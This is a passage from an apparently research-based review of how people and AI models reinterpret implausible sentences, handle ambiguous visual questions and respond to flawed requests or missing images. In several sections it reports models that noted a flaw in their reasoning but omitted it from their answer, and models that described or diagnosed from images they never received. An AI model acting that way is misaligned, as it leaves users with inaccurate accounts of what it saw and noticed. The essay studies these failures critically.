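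Bader and Meng could compare these explanations in German because the word for "the" is "der" before a masculine subject and "den" before a masculine object. "Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen" means that the bone has eaten the dachshund, with the object first. Swapping "den" and "der" makes it mean that the dachshund has eaten the bone, and also puts the subject first, as is usual in German. "Der Knochen hat den Dackel gegessen" also means that the bone has eaten the dachshund, but with the subject first. The same swap makes this sentence plausible too, but puts the object first, an order nearly seven times rarer in the collection of German sentences that they consulted.

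Readers often gave the sensible meaning to the object-first sentences but seldom to the subject-first ones. It made no difference whether the swap had to cross a main verb. Bader and Meng conclude that people answering yes-or-no questions consider swaps between grammatical words of the same type, and only if the result is a more common structure. They rarely consider that the writer mixed up the nouns, even when the literal meaning is that a bone eats a dog.

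### Whether the question causes the misreading

A reader who answers yes to "Did the daughter receive something?" may still have understood the sentence correctly. They may have understood that the candle received the daughter, found this absurd, and answered by common sense. Bader and Meng, who have defended this view in earlier work, distinguish errors in working out the meaning from errors made afterwards, during the task.

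Bader and Meng also suggest that the task changes the prior, which would explain why their readers often swapped nouns when correcting sentences but seldom did when answering questions. Asking readers to correct a sentence implies that something is wrong with it, so they think the strange meaning is less likely to be intended. *Evidence for integration of noisy linguistic evidence and prior expectations* compares yes-or-no answers with a task in which people repeated the sentences. It also links the non-literal answers to moments when something, such as a question, draws attention to the implausible meaning.

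Recordings of brain activity suggest that some correction starts earlier. In an experiment that Gibson's lecture describes, 24 people read sentences such as "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote". "Antidote" makes no sense there, but it resembles "anecdote". Another version ended in "hearse", which also makes no sense and doesn't resemble a word that would. "Antidote" set off a P600, a change in the brain's electrical activity that peaks roughly 600 milliseconds after a word, but "hearse" did not. So the response depended on whether a similar word would repair the sentence, and it occurred while people were reading, with only occasional questions to answer. It doesn't show which meaning the readers ended up with, so we can't use it to determine how many of the answers in the 2013 experiments were true misreadings.

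The distinction matters less for instructions than for a theory of reading. A robot or a colleague who understands an odd request literally but does the more usual thing has still departed from what the user said, and the user gets the same result as if the request had been misunderstood.

### Language models that read and do sums

Cai and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT reinterpreted implausible sentences much as people do. The result is dated because it concerns an early version of ChatGPT. It also doesn't show whether the model weighed the likelihood of an error against the sentence's plausibility or had learned from its training text how people respond to such sentences.

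Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, looked for the conditions that push a model towards the plausible reading. They started from sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", joined each to two further clauses to make it harder to keep track of, and asked questions such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" Seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered under three conditions:

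- In the single task, the model read the sentence and answered the question.
- In the noisy task, the researchers threaded sums through the sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", and told the model to ignore them.
- In the dual task, the model had to solve the sums as well and then answer the question.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini relied more on plausibility in the dual task. For four of the six sentence types, their accuracy on implausible sentences was lower than in the other tasks. The drop was clear for GPT-4o. It was reliable but tiny for o3-mini and o4-mini, which still answered nearly every question correctly.

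GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3, by contrast, relied on plausibility in the noisy task too, and having to solve the sums generally made no further difference. This looks more like what Gibson and colleagues found when they added errors to the filler sentences, since a text full of stray symbols is a reason to trust its wording less. The experiment can't show whether the models treated the symbols as such a reason or merely lost track of the grammar.

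Emura and Sugawara conclude that the sums took up resources that GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini would otherwise have used on grammar, much as a second task burdens a person's working memory. The noisy task contained the same numbers, which rules out the simplest alternative for these three models, that the presence of numbers alone caused the errors. But in the dual task a model also answers after dealing with the sums, and the extra distance from the sentence might affect its answer. Errors were most common with 30-digit numbers, which fits both explanations, since longer numbers make the sums harder and the text longer.

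The three OpenAI models made most of their errors on sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", and GPT-4o also often failed on passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Without their grammatical words, these become "chef send friend gift" and "bartender blend cocktail", which both describe ordinary events. A model that followed the order of the main words and ignored the rest would make these errors. A noisy-channel reader would not make the error on the passive, at least, because the repair involves two words.

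A tendency to answer yes also contributed to the errors. The three models made more errors when the right answer was no, as it is for the question about the bartender and the cocktail. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because their accuracy on implausible sentences also fell when the right answer was yes.

Emura and Sugawara gave people the same three tasks, using only the easiest sums. They recruited 33 native English speakers and kept the 14 who, like the models, did well enough on both the sums and the reading. These 14 were more accurate on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, by 2.5 percentage points in the single task, 3.5 in the noisy task and 6.4 in the dual task. The direction matches the result for GPT-4o, but a rise of about four points in a group of 14 could easily be chance, and the researchers ran no statistical test on it. The argument that load makes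 people rely on plausibility rests on earlier experiments, such as those on hearing loss.

The selection of sentences also weakens the comparison. Emura and Sugawara dropped every type of sentence on which a model scored below 80 per cent in the single task. For all seven models, this removed the type to which "The mother gave the candle the daughter" belongs, and the human participants' results led to the same exclusion. So models and people probably both have trouble with this construction even without sums to distract them, but the experiment doesn't show how load affects the sentences that people reinterpret most.

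### Models that miss a plausibility cue

Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, found that three models did not use plausibility well to choose between two readings that the grammar allowed. This may seem surprising if extra work makes models rely too much on plausibility. The test sentences were in Turkish and contained no errors. An English equivalent is "the servant of the actress who was on the balcony", where either the servant or the actress may have been on the balcony.

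Karakaş wrote 40 such sentences so that both readings were possible but one was more likely. In one about the bodyguard of a fashion model who ran away from reporters, the fashion model was probably the one who ran. Eighty-six Turkish speakers read the sentences and answered a question about who did what. Karakaş tested the language models by comparing the probabilities they gave to two short continuations, each spelling out one reading. The table shows how often each chose the main noun (the bodyguard or the servant in these examples).

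| | Main noun less plausible | Main noun more plausible | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3% | 65.2% | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-Turkish | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 90% | 70% | −20 |

People's choices followed plausibility closely, but the models' hardly did. Qwen3 mostly chose the main noun, and more often when it was the less plausible of the two. Turkish GPT-2 mostly chose the other noun, whatever the sentence was about.

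Turkish GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model each judged only 20 sentences of each kind, and Qwen3 judged only ten. None of the three shifts was statistically reliable when Karakaş counted choices, although a finer measure based on the probabilities confirmed that Qwen3 leaned the wrong way. With 20 sentences of each kind, a shift as large as people's would probably have shown up, so the results for the two smaller models point to a real difference from people. Karakaş left out the strongest models for Turkish, and a small model's failure in Turkish is poor evidence of how the best models of 2026 handle English. The method may also have disadvantaged the models, since people answered a direct question and the models did not.

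### Where people and models agree and differ

Emura and Sugawara found that plausibility can override grammar in some models, while Karakaş found models that barely respond to it. The two results are compatible. In Emura and Sugawara's sentences, one reading is impossible, since a cocktail cannot blend a bartender. In Karakaş's Turkish sentences, both readings could be true, and the reader has to judge which is likelier. Models may be better at ruling out impossible events than at telling likely events from less likely ones. But the experiments also differ in language, method and model size, and any of these could explain the different results.

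People and models are broadly similar in that both sometimes replace what a sentence says with something more sensible, and tend to do so when the sensible version uses nearly the same words. Extra noise makes people and at least some of the models do this more often.

People and language models differ in which sentences they reinterpret. Most people in the 2013 experiments took "The girl was kicked by the ball" literally, whereas GPT-4o often got such passives wrong when it also had to do sums. Its errors look more like those of a reader who skips the grammar and settles for a good-enough interpretation, and people also make such errors in some experiments with passives. While doing one-digit sums, the 14 people answered 75 per cent of the questions about implausible sentences correctly, but o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100 per cent even with harder sums. These two models rarely misread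 clear written sentences and were more literal than people.

The experiments on people have also measured more. Qian and Levy compared readers' corrections with the errors speakers make, and Van Os and colleagues recorded how sure listeners were of each word. Neither Emura and Sugawara nor Karakaş measured these things in models. Their work therefore doesn't show whether a model that reads "The chef sent the friend to the gift" as a sensible sentence realistically estimates how often people add a stray "to", or whether it gives the literal reading any weight.

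### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments includes a picture, so the prior comes entirely from general knowledge, which is much the same for every reader. With a photograph, the prior also depends on what is in view. A model that handles the candle sentence just as people do might therefore still bring the plate when someone asks for the crate.

A participant who wrongly decides that the daughter got the candle also loses nothing, and neither does anyone else. According to the theory, the seriousness of a mistake should affect whether a listener acts on a guess, but in these experiments it is close to zero. The experiments have no real speaker either. Except in the listening experiment, where the recording settles which word is correct, the researchers wrote the strange sentences on purpose, so "The mother gave the candle the daughter" has no intended meaning that would make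 a reading right or wrong.

Finally, the participants could not ask for clarification. A colleague who received that sentence in an email could reply "Do you mean *to* the daughter?", but the participants had to answer yes or no, and their answers don't show how sure they were. If 56 per cent of the answers are literal, every reader may have been torn between the two meanings, or some may have been certain of one and the rest certain of the other. Only readers who were torn would have had good reason to ask a clarifying question.

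## Experiments with questions that fit several things in a picture

In *RACQUET*, Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024) asked people and models questions about pictures and let them answer however they liked. Their main dataset has 500 questions about real photographs, and each question could refer to several things in its photograph. For example, "What color is the bus?" is paired with a photograph of a blue bus between two red ones.

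One of the researchers wrote the questions, following rules that kept any one object from being the obvious choice, which would remove the ambiguity. The largest candidate should be at most 50 per cent bigger than the next largest, and there should be no more than ten candidates. Jang and Kim note that someone who hears "What is that person wearing?" might answer if one person stands out, but ask "Which person?" if there are several.

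Because no single answer is correct, Testoni and colleagues sorted the replies by how they dealt with the ambiguity:

- **Explicit** replies ask which bus the user means, or give the colour of more than one.
- **Implicit** replies describe one bus but identify it, as in "The bus in the middle is blue". The user can then notice a misunderstanding.
- **High-risk** replies describe one bus as if there were no others: "The bus is red".

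Llama 3 70B, a language model, sorted the replies from the text alone. Its labels matched those of two people almost perfectly on a sample of 50 replies. A vision-language model that also had access to the photographs matched people's labels less well.

### How people and models replied

Four volunteers each answered 25 of the questions, and 91 of their 100 replies were explicit. About half of these were clarifying questions and half were lists. The eight models, which date from 2023 and 2024, were explicit much less often. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest share, at 43.3 per cent, and the models' explicit replies were all lists. Molmo 7B-D, a small open model, gave the fewest high-risk replies (17.1 per cent), largely because it often said which object it was describing. More than 79 per cent of the replies from the LLaVA models and Qwen-VL-Chat were high-risk.

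The human figure comes from a small sample, so one volunteer with unusual habits could have moved it by many points. The volunteers also had a hint, because their instructions said that some questions might be hard to understand without further context and that the conversation could continue, whereas the models received only the question. Still, the volunteers asked for clarification selectively. They also answered 25 unambiguous questions about the same photographs, and always described the right object directly.

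Testoni and colleagues gave three models a similar hint by adding "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question." Explicit replies became more common for GPT-4o and, to a lesser extent, LLaVA-34B, but less common for Molmo. Nearly all of these replies were still lists, so the hint in the volunteers' instructions probably doesn't explain why people asked questions and models did not.

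The dataset doesn't show how often ambiguous questions come up in practice, because the researcher wrote its questions to be ambiguous. About half of them concern simple properties such as colour or clothing. *IRIS* (2026) had ten participants each write questions about the same 50 images, 40 of them meant to be ambiguous. Two participants asked about a mug in a picture with two mugs.

The questions in RACQUET also have no intended referent, so the high-risk share measures how often a model guesses without saying so, not how often it misreads a user.

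### Which object the models choose

When a model described only one object, its choice was far from random. Testoni and colleagues used an image-segmentation tool to find the object described in each implicit or high-risk reply, then checked whether that object was the largest candidate or the one closest to the centre.

| Model | Largest or most central object chosen | Expected from random choice |
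|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA-34B | 76.1% | 51.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 76.6% | 49.5% |

The random figures are high because most photographs have only a few candidates, and up to two of them count as a match. If a model followed salience in some share of cases and chose at random in the rest, that share would have to be between about 51 and 59 per cent to produce these results. Salience had this effect even though the rules for writing questions excluded objects that clearly stood out.

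The segmentation tool may have exaggerated the effect. A reply such as "The bus is red" doesn't show which of two red buses the model meant, and the tool may tend to pick a large or central one.

In a further test, Testoni and colleagues made the candidates equally salient by generating 45 images of two people of similar size, equally far from the centre. When asked "What is the person wearing?", GPT-4o and Molmo described both people in all but one case. On 20 real photographs selected and cropped to match, GPT-4o always gave an explicit reply and Molmo did so in all but two cases. LLaVA-34B still mostly described one person.

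These results suggest that unequal salience encourages GPT-4o and Molmo to settle on one object, but the test also used pictures with only two candidates and asked about "the person", the wording both models handled best. In the main dataset, they already gave mostly explicit replies to questions about "the person", and about half as many explicit replies when the question was about "the woman" or "the kid".

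Testoni and colleagues say that salience does not affect people in this way, but the volunteers gave only nine replies that were not explicit, too few to establish this. People who had to choose one bus might also choose the largest. That could even be the best guess, if users more often ask about objects that stand out.

### When a stereotype fills the gap

A test of social stereotypes used the same 45 images. The two people in each image differed in gender, ethnicity or disability, and the question now included an adjective, as in "What is the assertive person wearing?" The images were meant to give no reason to apply the adjective to one person rather than the other. Earlier research had linked each adjective to a stereotype, for example that men are assertive or that disabled people are heroic.

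Most replies from GPT-4o, LLaVA-34B and Molmo described one person, usually the one who fitted the stereotype. Only Molmo came close to an even split between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical choices, and only for gender. The researchers classified all these replies by hand and found a similar pattern for gender on their 20 real photographs.

When the questions had no adjective, GPT-4o and Molmo nearly always described both people. When "assertive" or "heroic" was added, they did so less often than even in the main dataset. Grammar may be part of the reason, since "the heroic person" implies that only one of the two is heroic. This would explain why the models chose one person, but not why their choices followed the stereotype. In the noisy-channel account, the models relied on a prior about groups of people where the picture gave them no evidence.

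Testoni and colleagues did not ask people these questions, so the test can't show whether the models stereotype more than people do. They used only neutral or positive adjectives because negative ones triggered the models' safety refusals.

### Listing the candidates and still choosing one

A model might describe only one bus because it failed to detect the others. To test this, Testoni and colleagues asked three models to explain their reasoning step by step before answering. For a photograph of three aircraft, GPT-4o listed one blue tail and two red ones, and noted that the question did not specify which aircraft it meant. It then chose the central aircraft as "the most prominent one" and answered that the tail was red, although it had answered blue when it wasn't asked to explain its reasoning.

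GPT-4o mentioned more than one candidate somewhere in 69 per cent of its step-by-step replies. But none of the three models acknowledged the ambiguity in more than 16.1 per cent of its final answers, a much lower share than GPT-4o's when it answered directly. The phrase "the final answer" in the prompt may have contributed to the drop by suggesting that there should be just one.

In *Seeing is not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using their own ambiguous questions about photographs from the same collection. The table shows how often each model committed to one answer under four conditions. In the last condition, the prompt instructed the model to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fits, and then decide how to respond.

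| Model | No added help | Lists the candidates first | Picture has added marks | Marks plus inspect, judge, decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5% | 54.7% | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8% | 48.9% | 90.2% | 8.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 99.0% | 62.0% | 95.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.0% | 10.0% | 24.0% | 11.0% |

Marking the picture made little difference for four of the five models, so trouble seeing the objects can't be the main reason they guessed without saying so. The three-step prompt helped all five, and they still answered at least 99 per cent of the unambiguous questions directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed less help than the others, since it usually acknowledged the ambiguity once it had listed the candidates.

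The first column does not show that models became worse after 2024. Dai and colleagues don't print the prompt they used in that condition. If it asked for a short answer, it would have discouraged lists. They also counted any reply about a single object as a commitment, including replies that Testoni and colleagues would have called implicit. Three of the models answered at most 100 of the 457 ambiguous questions, and the study had no human comparison.

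Models don't always find every candidate, however. *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding* (Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino, 2026) asked 18 models to draw a box around every object that a request such as "Can you pass me the drink?" could refer to. It scored the boxes with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model marks wrong objects or misses right ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did best, at 0.65, while pairs of people who marked the same pictures scored about 0.94 against each other. The models missed right objects more often than they marked wrong ones.

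A model could be good at finding one object and still be poor at finding every object a request might refer to. Once the conversation had settled which object the speaker meant, Qwen3.5 27B located it in 82 per cent of cases, the best result of any model. On requests that were still ambiguous, it scored only 0.44, partly because it narrowed the choice too early. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had found in *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* that earlier models struggled to recognise this kind of ambiguity and to locate all the possible referents.

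Failing to find everything a question could refer to doesn't justify guessing without saying so. A model that finds three of the five buses in a picture has enough information to know that "the bus" is ambiguous.

### How a model marks the object in question

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, looked inside two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, for a sign of which object a question is about. These models process tokens in a series of stages called layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers. The researchers examined how the numbers for an object in the picture changed with the question.

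Most of the pictures were simple arrangements of coloured shapes. The researchers asked a model two questions about the same picture, such as what lies to the left of the blue square and what lies to its right. For each object, they took the model's numbers for it when it was the referent (the object in question) and subtracted the numbers for it when it was not. They averaged these differences over many pictures to get a "referent" direction, a fixed pattern of changes that marks an object as the referent, whatever its shape or colour.

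They then used this direction to change the model's answers. Suppose a red circle is to the left of a green circle, a blue triangle is to the right, and the question asks for the object on the left. Adding the direction to the model's representation of the triangle and subtracting it from that of the red circle made the model name the triangle instead. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this nearly always worked for position and yes-or-no questions, and about 60 per cent of the time for counting questions. Random changes of the same size worked less well. The direction also worked on real photographs, although it was derived from shapes.

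A second effect, in later layers, was a stronger representation of the referent's own colour and shape. When the researchers prevented any further changes to the numbers representing the referent, the model became less confident in the correct answer. So the model seems to mark an object first and then bring out the details needed to describe it.

The experiments show that the mark influences the answer, but not what determines where the model places it when three buses fit the question. Every test question had a clear answer, and the researchers chose which objects to alter. The counting results suggest that two objects can have the mark at once, because adding it to a second object could raise the model's count from one to two. If so, the mark itself doesn't limit a model to one bus. Measuring the mark's strength on each bus after an ambiguous question would show whether the largest bus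 gets the strongest mark.

The order of the input also limits how far the result applies. Song and colleagues put the question before the picture, so that it could affect how the model processed the picture. In the more common order, with the picture first, the question cannot do this because each token can draw only on those before it. The model must then use some other method to select what the question refers to.

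A model may also represent ambiguity internally without acting on it. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiSteer*, found that three recent open models almost never asked for clarification by default. Yet a simple classifier that used the internal state of one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, correctly classified questions as ambiguous or not 77.2 per cent of the time on one dataset and 93.8 per cent on another, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The classifier may have relied partly on the wording of the questions, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the model had compared the candidates in the picture.

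### Indirect requests that the picture does settle

Looking more closely at the three buses won't reveal which one the user means. *VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) tests the reverse case, in which the words are unclear but the picture settles their meaning. For example, someone who looks at a cluttered room and exclaims "Hey, this is a disaster!" may want another person to tidy up.

The dataset pairs 1,677 images from films and first-person videos with joking, sarcastic or idiomatic remarks to someone in the scene. The model has to choose the speaker's intention from four options. One wrong option is a literal reading of the remark, another fits a different scene, and the third resembles the right answer but mentions an object that isn't in the scene. In one case, the speaker wants someone to move a car, and the model has to tell from the image whether the car is blocking a fire hydrant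 or occupying a disabled parking space.

On a sample of 400 items, people chose correctly 94 per cent of the time. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 72.3 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 62.3 per cent. For most models, including these two, the most common mistake was choosing the literal option. This accounted for 60 of Qwen's 111 errors, but only four of people's errors.

The models made some use of the pictures. On the film scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 29.6 per cent right from the words alone and 74.2 per cent with the image. GPT-4o rose from 46.4 to 65.1 per cent with the image, and to 69.5 per cent when it received its own short caption instead. The caption mainly reduced errors about what was in the scene, which suggests that GPT-4o had trouble getting the relevant details directly from the image.

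With the buses, models use a minor feature of the picture, such as the size of a bus, to resolve an ambiguity they should leave open. The literal errors in VAGUE are the opposite, because models follow the wording even though the scene points to another meaning. GPT-4o made both kinds of error, so a general tendency to rely too much or too little on pictures can't explain its behaviour.

The gap between people and models in VAGUE is less certain than the scores suggest. GPT-4o wrote the remarks and the answer options. It scored 46.4 per cent without any image, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so some answers can probably be worked out from the wording alone. Human raters removed remarks they found unsuitable, which may have left items that people find easy. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The multiple-choice format also ruled out clarifying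 questions.

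## Experiments with requests for objects or images that are not there

A user can ask about an object that isn't in the picture, or about a picture that never arrived. Unlike a request about "the bus" when three buses are in view, such a request has no possible referent, so the model needs to notice that something is missing and tell the user.

Yan and colleagues tested whether models do this with RUMS, the suite that includes the desk with several computers. It has 654 pairs of a picture and an instruction, each with one of four flaws. OpenAI's o1 model drafted the instructions, and people rejected more than half of them. For absent objects, the researchers prompted o1 to write requests that could lead a model to invent things, so the suite can't show how often users make such requests.

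Six models from 2024 and 2025 gave free-form answers, and a language model judged from the text of each reply whether it pointed out the flaw. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, first for the instruction alone and then for a direct question about the flaw, such as "Is the referenced entity in the task actually present in the scene?"

| Flaw | Example | Pairs | o3, unprompted | o3, asked directly | GPT-4o, unprompted | GPT-4o, asked directly |
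|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent object | The condition of a frying pan, on a stove with no pans | 142 | 28.2% | 96.5% | 44.4% | 90.1% |
| Ambiguous reference | "Turn off the computer", with several on the desk | 82 | 37.8% | 97.6% | 37.0% | 95.1% |
| Contradictory facts | The brand of a lipstick, on a web page that gives two | 272 | 25.4% | 75.4% | 32.4% | 28.7% |
| Impossible goal | Moving a sofa through a doorway that is too narrow | 158 | 41.8% | 78.5% | 31.6% | 89.8% |
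| All | | 654 | 31.5% | 83.5% | 35.4% | 65.1% |

The four open models flagged only 7.5 to 22.5 per cent of the flaws unprompted. Yan and colleagues did not give people the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

### Whether models notice the flaw and keep quiet

Yan and colleagues conclude from the direct questions that the models have the necessary skills but don't use them unprompted. However, the correct answer seems to be the same for every item in a class. Whether an absent object is present is always answered no, and whether an ambiguous reference has several referents is always answered yes. The totals match this exactly, with 354 items having one answer and 300 the other. A model that learned one answer for each question could therefore score 100 per cent without looking at the pictures.

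Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 96 and 76 per cent on the two questions where the answer is no, but 18 and 3 per cent on the two where it is yes, which looks like a tendency to answer no. That tendency can't explain the results for o3 and GPT-4o, which did well on both kinds of question. But the word "actually" in the question about absent objects hints that the object may be missing. To rule out an effect of the wording, the researchers would have to ask the same question about pictures that do contain the object. On contradictions, the largest class, asking GPT-4o directly didn't help.

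In a second test, Yan and colleagues told the models to write their reasoning and their answer in separate tags. GPT-4o mentioned the flaw in its reasoning in 40.9 per cent of cases but in its answer in only 17.7 per cent, a gap of 23 points. For o3 the gap was about 15 points. The researchers infer that both models often recognise a problem but suppress it to comply with the user.

The results for each class support this less well. When an object was absent, o3 mentioned the absence in its reasoning in 21.1 per cent of cases and in its answer in 21.8 per cent, so there was no gap for suppression to explain. Almost all of o3's overall gap between reasoning and answers, and about two thirds of GPT-4o's, came from contradictions. If the instruction is to find the brand of a lipstick, a model that follows the format may well discuss the conflict in its reasoning and give only a name in its answer.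 A user who read the whole reply would still learn about the conflict.

The format also lowered the scores. GPT-4o's answers flagged the flaw half as often with the tags as without them, and o3's score fell even further. In one of the paper's examples of suppression, GPT-4o noted that there were several laptops on the desk and then explained how to shut down each one, although the scoring rules appear to accept that as a good way to handle the ambiguity.

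There is better evidence that GPT-4o left out problems it had noticed. In the impossible tasks, its reasoning mentioned the flaw in 46.8 per cent of cases, but its answer did so in 26.6 per cent. When objects were absent, o3 behaved more like a model that doesn't check the picture. It could say that an object was missing when asked, but in about four cases out of five neither its reasoning nor its answer mentioned this. Telling a model to check the picture might fix this problem, but telling it to be more candid wouldn't.

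### Prompts that lead models to ask

Yan and colleagues also tried three remedies. The first was a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) that told the model to be cautious and to put correctness above compliance. The second allowed the model to ask one clarifying question instead of answering, and the third required it to ask one. The researchers counted a question as a success if it was relevant to the flaw.

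| Model | No remedy | Cautious system prompt | Optional question | Compulsory question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.5% | 46.3% | 32.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 50.6% | 58.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 22.8% | 53.4% | 62.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.2% | 20.6% | 25.2% | 49.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.5% | 16.4% | 80.3% | 66.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 16.7% | 22.9% | 11.5% | 46.9% |

The cautious system prompt helped o3 and GPT-4o overall but made them slightly worse at flagging ambiguous references. When o3 could ask questions but didn't have to, it asked one in only 13.8 per cent of cases, although nearly all its questions were relevant. Yan and colleagues write that every model benefited from the option to ask, but their figures show that Phi-3.5-Vision did worse with it.

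Every item in RUMS is flawed, so a model that questioned every request could get full marks and still be tiresome to use. InternVL2.5-8B asked a question in 91 per cent of cases. It may have detected the flaws, or it may have been likely to ask about almost any request. In terms of the theory of when to ask, the test counts the loss from a wrong guess but not the penalty for asking.

Requiring a model to ask a question means the experiment can't test whether it would choose to ask. It does test whether the model can ask about the right thing, and o3's 94.6 per cent is better evidence of that ability than a yes-or-no answer. But a model that has to ask something might ask where the frying pan is when the pan is in plain view, and only testing it on requests without flaws could reveal this.

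### Unclear and missing instructions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *MMPCBench*. Their main test has 3,146 flawed questions in nine subjects, made by altering exam-style questions in 12 ways. They gave it to 14 models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and two of the 14 models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether each reply explicitly said that something was wrong with the question. Replies that stated their assumption counted, but those that corrected the flaw without mentioning it did not.

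One chemistry question is about the arrow that starts at the oxygen and points to nitrogen, but the diagram has two such arrows. GPT-5.2 chose one and answered without mentioning the other. The table shows how often some of the models flagged five kinds of flaw, and how often they wrongly flagged questions that had no flaw.

| Model | Ambiguous wording | Unclear task | No instruction | No image | Unrelated image | Sound question |
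|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.5% | 48.3% | 25.0% | 71.0% | 93.0% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7% | 21.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 74.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.4% | 19.7% | 9.3% | 28.7% | 83.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.1% | 24.1% | 46.3% | 44.7% | 30.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.5% | 30.7% | 37.0% | 44.7% | 38.0% | Not reported |
| Average of all 14 | 15.7% | 23.1% | 27.2% | 46.0% | 56.9% | Not reported |

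On average, models flagged an unrelated image more than three times as often as ambiguous wording. They may rarely flag ambiguous wording because they can still give a plausible answer. The low scores for missing instructions are harder to interpret, because a model that receives only a picture can reasonably describe it, yet a plain description would count as a failure under the scoring rules.

The last column comes from 639 questions that Li and colleagues tested both with and without a flaw. Qwen3-VL-235B caught 58.8 per cent of the flawed versions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 39.6 per cent, but Qwen also raised twelve times as many false alarms. If one request in ten were flawed, then in 100 requests Qwen would catch about six of the ten flaws and raise 17 false alarms, while Claude would catch four and raise one or two. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful an uncaught flaw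 would be. The false alarms also show that Qwen caught more flaws partly because it flags more questions in general, whether or not they are flawed.

Li and colleagues also had a better test of whether models suppress what they notice. For five models, they compared the final reply with the reasoning that the model writes by default, so they didn't need special tags. On average, the reasoning flagged 47 per cent of the flaws and the reply 28 per cent. In one case, a question gave a chocolate company's direct labour cost as $35,000, but the table in the picture gave $25,000. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted the discrepancy and found that each figure led to one of the answer options. It chose the figure in the question and did not mention the discrepancy in its reply.

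Models sometimes identify a problem in their reasoning but leave it out of their reply. But the reasoning missed more than half of the flaws, so more of the errors came from not noticing a flaw than from not reporting it. Some omissions may be sensible, if the model also raises doubts about sound questions in its reasoning and then drops them. When Claude's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the share of flaws mentioned in its replies rose from 39.3 to 46.7 per cent, and it left out fewer of the problems it had noticed. The test had only 120 questions, so that gain is suggestive at most.

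### Pictures that never arrived

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that only make sense with a picture, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models as text alone. They call a reply a mirage if it describes or relies on the missing picture without expressing any doubt. A mirage differs from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model gives false details about a picture it has received.

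The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions about missing images as if they could see them more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When asked to identify an object in the sky, one model named Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon.

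Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Adding the common test instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most mirage rates to between 90 and 100 per cent. Models detected the missing picture more often in consumer chat apps than through developer interfaces. But when Asadi and colleagues added the line "Number of attachments: 1", the apps produced mirages at similar rates to the developer interfaces. A careful reader could have pointed out that the line was false, but it imitates information that software may add to a message, so a failed upload could put a model in the same position.

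Users have come across the problem by accident or for fun. *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* (Gangwar, June 2026) reported that both chatbots would "restore" a photo that nobody had attached by generating a new one. According to *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), o3 answered questions about deleted images 86.7 per cent of the time in OpenAI's own tests.

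Newer models have not solved it. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, questions with the right picture, a black image or an unrelated picture. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered between 76 and 100 per cent of the questions whose picture was black or unrelated. (The paper gives lower figures, 57.3 to 75 per cent, because it also counts the questions with the right picture in the total.)

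Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, including skin moles and chest X-rays, 200 times each. The prompts again stated that there was one attachment, though there was none. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, but the model diagnosed disease more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload fails, a patient could be given an alarming diagnosis based on an image the model never received.

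### Why a model invents a picture

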